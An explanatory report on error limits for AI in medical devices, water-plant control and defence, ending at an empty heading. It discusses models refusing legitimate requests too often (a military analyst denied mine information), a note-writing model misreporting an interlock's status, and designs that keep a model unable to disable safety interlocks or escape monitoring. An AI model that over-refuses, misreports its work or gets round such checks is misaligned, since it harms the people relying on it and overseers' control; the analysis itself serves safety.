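On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content. The paper sets no policy, and the agency's page for it states that it isn't draft guidance and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. After the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main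 guidance took years to follow.

The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes four levels of independence:

- information that doesn't direct the user, such as a score for the risk of heart disease
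- information that directs an action, such as going to an emergency department
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low in risk, while advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose ranks high, although both are only text. Risk also depends on severity when the system acts autonomously, so prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

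A function can move up the grid when its user is less able to recognise a wrong answer, as a patient may be compared with a doctor, or a generalist compared with a specialist. It can also move up when a conversation that begins with general information gradually turns into instructions, so the FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction any less directive. The FDA also counts errors in both directions, because a tool that sends everybody to the emergency department does harm too.

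The two axes cover severity and, roughly, the chance that somebody stops an error before it does damage, but not how often the device makes errors. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

### Assessing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency" assessment for medical devices that use generative AI, similar to the way doctors are assessed, because nobody can test every question a patient might type. Doctors also qualify without facing every case they might later meet. They pass exams, then work under supervision, and continue to be assessed.

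The first stage, benchmarking, would use many standard tests outside the clinic. Innolitics counts ten elements: three on safety, four on clinical skill, two on whether performance holds across conditions and groups of patients, and one for devices that carry out tasks by themselves. A device could fail by being overconfident about disputed evidence, drifting outside its purpose after a long conversation, or refusing too often. Testers would also repeat and reword questions to see whether the answers change.

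The second stage, clinical confirmation, would test the device under real or realistic conditions. The FDA lists five methods:

- running the device on past patients' data
- running it silently alongside real care
- using trained actors as patients
- asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases
- a prospective clinical study, which might be a randomised trial

Not every device would need a prospective study. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA asks what a device should be compared with, and suggests a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician in practice. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that for some uses, the test may be of the clinician and the AI together. A device might also be compared with what a patient would have without it, which could be a long wait for care or no care.

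In both stages, the FDA would assess the finished product as people will use it, so a developer's score for the model alone would rarely be enough.

### Monitoring and the master file

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It suggests repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes to the model, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for gradual decline in performance. Innolitics, which makes its money from small device companies, strongly supports this approach. It correctly points out that a premarket study tests one version of a device at one time, and it adds that the study's cost can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything.

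Monitoring gives less protection when harmful errors are rare. Suppose clinicians review 1,000 conversations a month from a device whose limit is 1 harmful error in 5,000 conversations. At that limit, they expect to find one error every five months. If the error rate becomes ten times worse, they expect to find two a month, with a 14% chance of finding none in the first month. Clinicians can therefore detect a large decline within a few months, but they can't confirm that a new device meets its limit until many patients have used it. Relying on monitoring after release is therefore easier to defend for a device that assesses rashes than for one that advises on insulin doses.

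When a medical device runs on another company's model, the device maker also has to monitor for updates to that model, and the FDA asks how the maker would detect and assess them.

The FDA proposes a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" for information about the model itself. The model's developer would send the FDA confidential information, such as the source of its training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups of patients and a commitment to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that the file wouldn't authorise the model for any use. Each device maker would still have to prove that its device is safe and effective.

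This would partly solve the problem for hospitals and device makers that can't get information from their suppliers. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a developer that earns little from medicine may not think the paperwork is worthwhile. A hospital that uses an ordinary chat assistant for triage would also gain little, because the file serves companies that apply to the FDA.

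### What commenters asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, an association for people who work in regulation. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies held responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Healthcare Dive reports that medical groups took a similar position in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, in which patients asked for stronger reporting and device companies opposed new requirements.

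The clinicians' argument is strong for faults in the model but weaker for the share of errors that staff catch, because a manufacturer can't observe that share without the hospital's help.

*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models. The Chamber supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, since two companies could now place similar devices in different squares. It fears that a small difference in description could bring a large difference in burden, and that companies would then design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. It also dislikes the word "competency", which suggests a general ability like a human's, and prefers testing each task the device is meant to perform.

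The Chamber's most important objection is that the FDA shouldn't presume a tool is riskier because patients use it. A tool that helps a patient prepare questions for an appointment is safer than one that changes the patient's dose. But a patient acting alone is usually the only check on the tool's answer, so the presumption seems reasonable until a company has tested its tool with patients.

### The first clearances

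The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology. Few of their makers used a model with broad training. Aidoc did, training a foundation model on medical images and building triage tools on it. The FDA cleared one that flags possible rib fractures on CT scans in 2025, and a broader one for acute abdominal conditions in January 2026. These tools move suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. They don't write a diagnosis, and a radiologist still reads every scan, so an error mostly affects how long patients wait for their scans to be read.

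Aidoc also wants to use AI to draft radiologists' reports. The FDA gave that product breakthrough status, according to MarketScale's *FDA clears UpDoc's LLM diabetes app, grants Aidoc breakthrough status* (2026). This status offers a company faster review and more contact with the agency, but doesn't authorize the company to sell the product.

UpDoc, a small American company, makes an app similar to the one in the insulin example. The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* restricts it to adults with type 2 diabetes who have a prescription. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software computes the instructions from the clinician's plan.

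In June 2026 UpDoc announced that its platform was the first of its kind cleared by the FDA to use patient-facing large language models. Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service had told Congress that the FDA didn't appear to have authorised any generative AI device. The FDA's summary of UpDoc's platform describes a "Conversation Service" but never mentions a language model, so a researcher relying on the public record before the announcement had no way to tell that the platform used one. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) left open whether UpDoc was referring to the December clearance. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) later linked the announcement to that clearance.

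UpDoc's claim is therefore probably right in a narrow sense. The FDA cleared a device in which a language model talks to patients but doesn't choose doses. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a fixed algorithm contains all the dosing logic.

This design prevents the most serious error, an invented dose, but leaves one that is harder to notice. According to Innolitics, the main question becomes whether the model extracts the right facts and passes them on. If a patient says that his blood sugar was 180 yesterday and 95 this morning, and the model records 180 as the latest reading, the calculator will correctly apply its formula to the wrong number and may raise a dose that it should have left alone. The app can also take readings directly from a glucose meter, which avoids this problem, just as connecting a hospital summary to the bedside monitor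 does.

The FDA cleared the app as equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator. UpDoc submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and doesn't include how often the app records a wrong reading, which is the most important missing figure for a buyer who wants to apply a numerical limit.

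### When the public uses a chatbot

A good model can still give poor advice if people don't know what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and decided what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

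| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group. They often left out important details, and when a model suggested the right condition, they didn't always accept it. Testing the models alone would have revealed almost none of these problems.

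The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and today's are much better. But lack of medical knowledge wasn't the main reason people failed to name the condition. Given the full description, these models already identified a condition almost 95% of the time, so a more knowledgeable model could improve on that by only about five points. Newer models may have narrowed the gap by asking better questions, but only another study with real people would show by how much.

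In the 2026 study *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave OpenAI's consumer health service 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of conditions. The service recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of its responses to emergencies, including some involving a dangerous complication of diabetes. In borderline cases, it was more likely to change its advice when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

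In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera replied that the test resembled an exam. The service had to choose one of four letters and couldn't ask questions. When they gave five recent models messages like those a patient might write, triage improved, and some models that had failed an asthma case when they had to pick from set options got it right when they could answer in free text.

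The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate in ordinary use. But the reply doesn't show that the product is safe, because it also tested models on written messages rather than with worried people. Bean and colleagues found the largest losses in performance when people used the models. A developer that wants to set an error limit for health questions in its app should measure what users decide to do after the conversation.

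### Children and people in distress

Clinicians usually know a patient's age and can see if the patient is upset, but a consumer app has to infer both from text. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI trained its model to better handle conversations about self-harm and suicide. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the new version behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in normal use. The company also defined the desired behaviour and graded the responses itself.

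Other safeguards can be inconsistent. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health showed crisis messages more reliably when a person with suicidal thoughts described no method than when they described one, even though a specific plan usually signals greater danger.

OpenAI now estimates a user's age from their behaviour and applies stricter settings to accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18. An adult who is wrongly restricted can remove the restrictions by proving their age. This makes a wrong restriction less harmful, so the company can justify a low threshold for applying the stricter settings, just as a fallback model justifies a stricter filter. Proving age doesn't help a 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult.

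California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, sets minimum protections for "companion" chatbots, a category that may well include general assistants. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must remind users known to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That count won't reveal conversations in which a referral should have appeared and didn't. Like the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the law doesn't specify how much failure is tolerable.

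### Whether a nurse catches 90% of errors

The hospital has a check that the chat app lacks, and it would like credit for it. Its limit of 1 harmful error in 5,000 uses assumed that nobody caught the mistake first, because the 5% chance of harm came from urgent patients who had really waited too long. If a nurse reviews every suggestion and catches 90% of the errors, only a tenth reach a patient. The chance that an error harms somebody falls from 0.05 to 0.005:

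*p* ≤ 1 / (100,000 × 0.005) = 1 in 500

By the rule of three, the hospital then needs 1,500 tests without a failure instead of 15,000, a tenfold reduction that depends on one assumption about the nurse. If it tests only urgent patients, it needs 150, which it could collect in less than a week.

Research on over-reliance gives little support for the 90% figure. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level graded about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced got 45.5% right and the least experienced got 19.8%.

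Doctors who edit AI-drafted text also seem to miss errors. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

The table shows what would happen if the hospital accepted an assistant with an error rate of 1 in 500, or 200 harmful errors a year, and the nurses then performed like the radiologists.

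| Share of errors caught | Errors that reach patients | Expected harms a year | Limit the assistant should have met | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, the hospital's assumption | 20 | 1 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| 45.5%, most experienced radiologists | 109 | 5.5 | about 1 in 2,700 | about 8,200 |
| 19.8%, least experienced radiologists | 160 | 8 | about 1 in 4,000 | about 12,000 |

These percentages don't transfer directly to triage. Nurses may catch wrong suggestions more easily, because they can see the patient, and noticing that a grey, sweating patient shouldn't be in the slow queue is easier than choosing the exact grade of a mammogram. But the radiologists met wrong suggestions often. With one error in 500 arrivals, a nurse who sees 60 patients a shift would meet one about every eight shifts, and long runs of correct suggestions teach people to stop checking.

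Small changes matter too. A nurse who catches 80% instead of 90% sounds nearly as good, but lets twice as many errors through.

The hospital can measure how often its nurses catch errors by adding wrong suggestions to simulated cases. If nurses catch 30 out of 30, it can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors like those. The planted errors should be plausible, including some based on outdated blood pressure readings, and rare enough that nurses don't expect them. The test should also cover a busy night shift. It could compare the usual screen with one that hides the assistant's suggestion until the nurse has made a first judgement, which takes longer but gives the nurse a judgement to compare with the suggestion. The hospital should hold the assistant to 1 in 5,000 until it has those results.

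## Critical infrastructure

Unlike a triage nurse, who can look at the patient, an operator at a water plant can't see how much chlorine is in the water, so the operator and an AI adviser both rely on instruments. Plants that handle dangerous chemicals have therefore long used automatic devices that limit the effects of a wrong decision, whoever makes it. With these devices, the model's error limit at the water plant can be a hundred times higher, but only under strict conditions.

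### Control and protection

A plant's control system keeps the process running normally. At a water plant, it measures the flow and the chlorine level and adjusts the dosing pump to hold a set-point, the target value that an operator has entered. A separate protection system acts only when the chlorine level passes a fixed limit. It then stops the pump, regardless of what the control system is doing. Engineers keep the two systems apart because a fault in the control system is one of the dangers the protection system guards against.

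Prelectronics, an electronics company, lists three typical parts of an automatic safety function: a sensor, a logic solver that decides whether to act, and a final element, such as a valve. Engineers often call a device that blocks a dangerous action an interlock. Some protection needs no electronics. For example, a utility can install a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, a limit that software cannot override.

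### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Olivier Iddir, a risk engineer, describes the levels as order-of-magnitude bands of risk reduction. A function's level depends on the chance that it fails when needed if it has to act no more than about once a year, and on its rate of dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more often.

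| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if it acts often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs summarises SIL 2 as at most one dangerous failure per 100 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act. An interlock that fails once in 100 demands is therefore on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

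An interlock can break without anyone noticing, because months may pass before the plant needs it. If hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate of *λ* a year and technicians test the device every *T* years, the average chance that it is broken when needed is about *λT*/2. With *λ* at 0.02, the chance is 1 in 100 if they test it every year and 1 in 50 if they test it every two years.

### Why a language model can't be the protective device

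The numerical target for SIL 1 isn't demanding. By the rule of three, 30 representative tests without a failure would support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10, and a good language model could probably pass them on a simple alarm task. SIL 1's requirements for the software development process are harder to meet.

IEC 61508 distinguishes random failures, which happen when hardware wears out, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification or design. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. To prevent them, the standard requires engineers to specify what the software does under each condition, use development methods suited to the software's safety integrity level (SIL), and trace each safety requirement through the design to a test. Its tables of techniques list artificial intelligence for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above.

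A language model has no such specification, because its behaviour comes from training. Nobody can identify the weights that carry out an instruction such as "stop the pump above this chlorine level". CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, says that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different answers. A utility can reduce the randomness, but a slightly different wording of the input may still change the answer.

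### What the security agencies advise

The joint guidance covers operational technology, meaning programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible information. Language models usually run on a company's business network, perhaps with data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machinery.

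CISA and its partners say people are responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use. Operators should take part in critical decisions and know how to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. The agencies urge caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it.

They also advise operators to decide in advance when the plant will return to conventional automation or manual control, for example if the AI's performance drops below a threshold. Staff need to keep practising manual operation, or this fallback won't work. Contracts should let the operator disable AI features, and vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. Such a disclosure could warn a water utility about a fault that another customer found.

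The guidance is voluntary and doesn't include a maximum error rate. Its worked example, an AI system that predicts generator failures, has a target of 25% less downtime but requires only that false alarms be "rare", which is too vague to test. If a real fault occurs once a year and a false alarm once a week, 52 of every 53 alarms are false, and operators will soon ignore them.

Newer American work hasn't yet supplied the missing figures. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced that the standards agency NIST would develop a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transportation among the sectors. The profile is meant to address predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (losing performance gradually instead of failing all at once).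 But the note is a plan, and Sheh and Stanley ask operators for examples and problems.

On 1 December 2026 the US Department of Energy published a security profile for cloud services in the energy sector. According to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), the profile is entirely voluntary. It is relevant to utilities that use a model through a supplier's cloud, but a model can still give wrong advice when access to it is secure.

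### Three functions of the same model under EU law

Suppose a government has designated a utility as critical, and the utility uses one model to draft maintenance notes, advise on chemical doses and change a set-point. The EU AI Act's entry for critical infrastructure covers only safety components, so the risk class of each function depends on whether it protects people or could endanger them if it fails.

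The maintenance notes are probably outside the high-risk class, because the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude a similar tool that helps people use a technical guide for network maintenance.

The dosing advice is harder to classify, because the draft's examples for electricity support both answers. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdown procedures. A system that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not high-risk, because it only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A dosing adviser fits both descriptions, and the operator's approval doesn't settle which one applies.

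A model that changes the chlorine set-point is probably a safety component. The closest comparison in the draft is road traffic, where software that adjusts the traffic lights is a safety component but software that analyses traffic without triggering changes is not. The model likewise controls something that can directly hurt people. In its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the exception for minor tasks to be of little use here, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than support someone else's work.

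Because the draft takes backup devices into account, installing an interlock may take the model out of the high-risk class. The AI Act's testing duties would then no longer apply. The plant would still depend on the model meeting an error limit, but the utility would have to enforce that limit itself.

The entry also largely leaves out failures that interrupt a service without directly injuring anyone. The draft excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, even though, according to the draft, a malfunction could affect the electricity supply. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission is monitoring proposals to extend the entry to systems integral to reliability and continuity.

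### How much an interlock relaxes the target

Without an interlock, the water plant's limit is 1 dangerous error in a million uses. Showing that the model meets this limit takes about 3 million tests with no dangerous errors. An interlock that fails once in 100 demands relaxes the limit to 1 in 10,000.

The utility now needs about 30,000 clean tests, which is equal to three years of consultations instead of 300 years. It could collect many of the cases from past records or a good simulator.

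The interlock qualifies for this credit only if it is independent of the model, covers the hazard in question, and is inaccessible to the model. The table shows how much of the benefit is lost when one of these conditions is not met.

| Situation | Dangerous doses the interlock misses | Highest tolerable error rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interlock | all | 1 in a million | 3 million |
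| Interlock works as assumed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| In 5% of cases, one faulty sensor misleads both model and interlock | about 6 in 100 | about 1 in 60,000 | about 180,000 |
| Half the dangerous errors are doses that are too low, which the interlock can't detect | about 50 in 100 | about 1 in 500,000 | about 1.5 million |
| Staff leave the interlock switched off for four days a year | about 2 in 100 | about 1 in 21,000 | about 63,000 |

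Independence requires the interlock to have its own sensor and logic. A draft of part of the standard (IEC, 1997) used a factor, *β*, to account for common-cause failures and included tables for estimating it. A utility has no comparable table for a language model and an interlock, so it should look for anything the two share, including power supplies and the technicians who calibrate their sensors.

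**Coverage** is easy to overlook because people think first of too much chlorine, but too little can also make a town ill because germs survive in the water. An interlock that stops the pump at a high reading doesn't protect against a low dose, and stopping the pump would lower the dose further. The utility needs a second function that detects a low dose and stops the water from leaving the plant.

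The model must also be unable to switch off the interlock or change its limits. CISA and its partners recommend pushing data from the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network.

Maintenance notes can affect the interlock even if the model has no access to the plant's network. Suppose the log records the interlock as working and later as switched off for repair. A model that sometimes reports the older of two values may write that the interlock is working, and the next shift may believe the note. Note-writing, the function with the lowest legal class, can therefore weaken the protection that the other two depend on. A technician should confirm the interlock's status at the device.

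An interlock can also absorb only so many errors. If operators enter one in ten of the adviser's dangerous doses, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 creates a demand on the interlock about once in ten years. An error rate of 1 in 500 would create two demands a year. The standard's measure for the interlock would then be failures per hour, and the figure of 1 in 100 would no longer apply.

If the model changes the set-point itself, it bypasses the operator who would otherwise catch nine in ten errors. Even with the interlock, the target error rate tightens to 1 in 100,000 if the model makes 10,000 changes a year. At one change every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, the target returns to roughly 1 in a million. A utility should therefore probably leave such changes to a conventional controller and use the model only for advice.

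### When many utilities use one model

Suppose 1,000 utilities use the same model and each meets its target of one contamination in a thousand years. On average, one of them has a contamination each year. If their failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is about 1 in 9 million.

Suppose 1,000 water plants use the same AI model, and each has a contamination on average once in a thousand years. If the plants fail independently, the country has about one contamination a year. But one bad update could instead affect all 1,000 plants at once, once in a thousand years. Each utility's average risk would be the same in both cases, so its own risk calculation would not show the difference. The country, however, would have a long period without contamination and then a disaster that exhausts the supplies of bottled water and the staff who could help.

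Local interlocks help here too. If the update produces one dangerous dose at each of 1,000 plants and operators enter a tenth of them, 100 doses reach the pumps. Interlocks that each miss 1 in 100 would let about one through. This works only if the interlocks don't share a fault, which is a reason not to buy the same device for every plant. Operators may also make the same mistake, because a wrong dose that looks plausible at one plant will probably look plausible at others.

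An interlock doesn't help when the model becomes unavailable. If hundreds of utilities had depended on Fable 5 when export controls interrupted access to it, they would all have had to go back to manual work on the same day, possibly with operators who were out of practice.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure, arguing that a single attack on AI companies, data centres or hardware could have cascading effects across industries (SC Media, *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, 2026). Designation would bring federal help with security, but would do less to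 address ordinary model faults, which can occur without an attack.

Staggering updates would be a cheaper precaution. If ten plants ran each new version for a month before the rest adopted it, a fault that appeared in that month would affect ten towns instead of 1,000. Using several different models could also help, to the extent that they make different mistakes. A regulator or the developer would have to organise either measure, because a utility doesn't know which model the others use.

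### Evidence from real plants

There is little public evidence about the use of language models in plant operations. Known uses tend not to involve plant controls. In November 2024, for example, Pacific Gas and Electric announced a generative AI tool for searching technical documents at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. There is no well-documented public case of a language model's advice causing physical harm at a utility, but this is not reassuring because too little is known about how many utilities use such advice.

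There is more evidence of danger from attackers. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after roundtables with nearly 70 participants, reports that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers. The coalition represents an industry that would benefit from more security spending. Attacks that use AI are also weak evidence of how often a utility's own model makes mistakes.

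In February 2021, in an incident that didn't involve AI, someone changed the set-point for sodium hydroxide at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. An operator noticed and changed it back. Officials first blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later said it was probably an employee's mistake. The error was easy to spot because the number was so extreme, whereas a language model might make a less obvious one, such as setting a dose that suits yesterday's flow but not today's.

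European reporting rules may not fill the gap. The EU directive on critical entities requires operators of essential services to report disruptions within 24 hours. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, they would need to file an additional report under the AI Act only for violations of fundamental rights. If a model's advice led to water contamination, the operator could therefore report it to the water authorities but not to the AI regulator. Unless that first report names the model and its version, nobody will be able to connect the incident with a similar one at another plant.

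## Defence

No civilian regulator sets an error limit for military AI, and the EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems. In the United States, commanders, weapons reviewers and contracts set the limits. In 2026 the US Department of Defense fought Anthropic in two courts after the company refused one of its contract terms. If soldiers act on a wrong AI summary, the officers who investigate usually belong to the organisation that accepted the risk, whereas a water utility has to report a serious disruption to a civilian authority.

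### Commanders, weapons reviewers and contracts

The Pentagon separates equipment risks, which acquisition officials accept, from mission risks, which commanders accept. A language model blurs this division. If it gives an outdated position for a column of vehicles, the fault lies in the equipment. But the harm depends on whether the commander is planning a patrol or an air strike, so an acquisition official can't choose one error limit that suits both.

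Weapons need further approval. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version requires such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though a person need not approve every shot. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development starts and again before troops use them. The Pentagon must also test them in realistic conditions and minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but the directive sets no maximum error rate.

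OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cited the January 2023 version of the department's policy in February 2026, so that version was evidently still in force then. Because the policy is the department's own, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

The intelligence summariser probably falls outside the directive, because it doesn't select or attack targets itself. But a commander may choose a target based on its summaries. Its error limit therefore depends on the commanders who use it and on the Pentagon's purchase contract.

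### When a refusal costs lives

False reports and omissions by a military model can get people killed. The model can also fail by refusing a legitimate request. If an analyst asks which roads the enemy has mined and the model declines to discuss explosives, a convoy may leave without that information.

The formula for tolerable harm needs another term to cover this. Let *r* be the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses, and *g* the chance that a refusal harms somebody. The condition becomes:

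*N* × (*p* × *h* + *r* × *g*) ≤ *L*

Suppose an army requests 10,000 summaries of reports a year. The model makes a harmful error in 1 in 2,000 of them, and a tenth of those errors hurt somebody, which gives 5 errors and 0.5 harms a year. It also refuses 1 request in 200, and 1 refusal in 100 hurts somebody, which gives 50 refusals and another 0.5 harms. Each refusal is less likely to hurt somebody than an error is, because an analyst notices a refusal and can read the original reports instead, while a wrong summary looks like a right one.

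During an attack there may be no time to read the originals. If *g* rises to 0.1, the refusals cause 5 harms a year, ten times as many as the errors. The developer could train the model to refuse less, but it may then answer when the evidence is too weak, which would raise *p*, so an army has to measure both refusals and errors.

### Claude and Claude Gov, layer by layer

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models built for national-security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Claude Gov with the commercial product in unusual detail.

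| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic supplies models tailored to national-security users |
| Real-time safeguards | They detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | They record a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores |
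| Usage policy | Anthropic's standard restrictions apply | The policy permits foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

Claude Gov's monitoring can't block anything, so any refusal has to come from the model's training. The two remaining prohibitions are promises in a contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and can't see how the Pentagon uses the model.

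Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. To change its behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. They give the replacement prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. The Pentagon is therefore better protected against unannounced updates than most hospitals or utilities are.

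However, the arrangement makes faults harder to fix. If Claude Gov gives a vehicle's outdated position, Anthropic will learn of the error only if someone with the right clearance reports it. Tests of commercial Claude can't fully replace that feedback, because the models differ.

### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

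On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The clause covers what the Pentagon may do with a model but sets no limit on how often the model may be wrong. An attack can be lawful even if the software used to help plan it is too unreliable for the job. A developer that signs the clause therefore leaves the Pentagon to decide how reliable the model must be.

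Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier to protect sensitive systems from sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

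The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he made the designation formal under two laws, and a few days later the Pentagon told its units to remove Claude within 180 days. Because the laws send disputes to different courts, Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March.

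The early rulings conflicted. The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

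### Anthropic's argument

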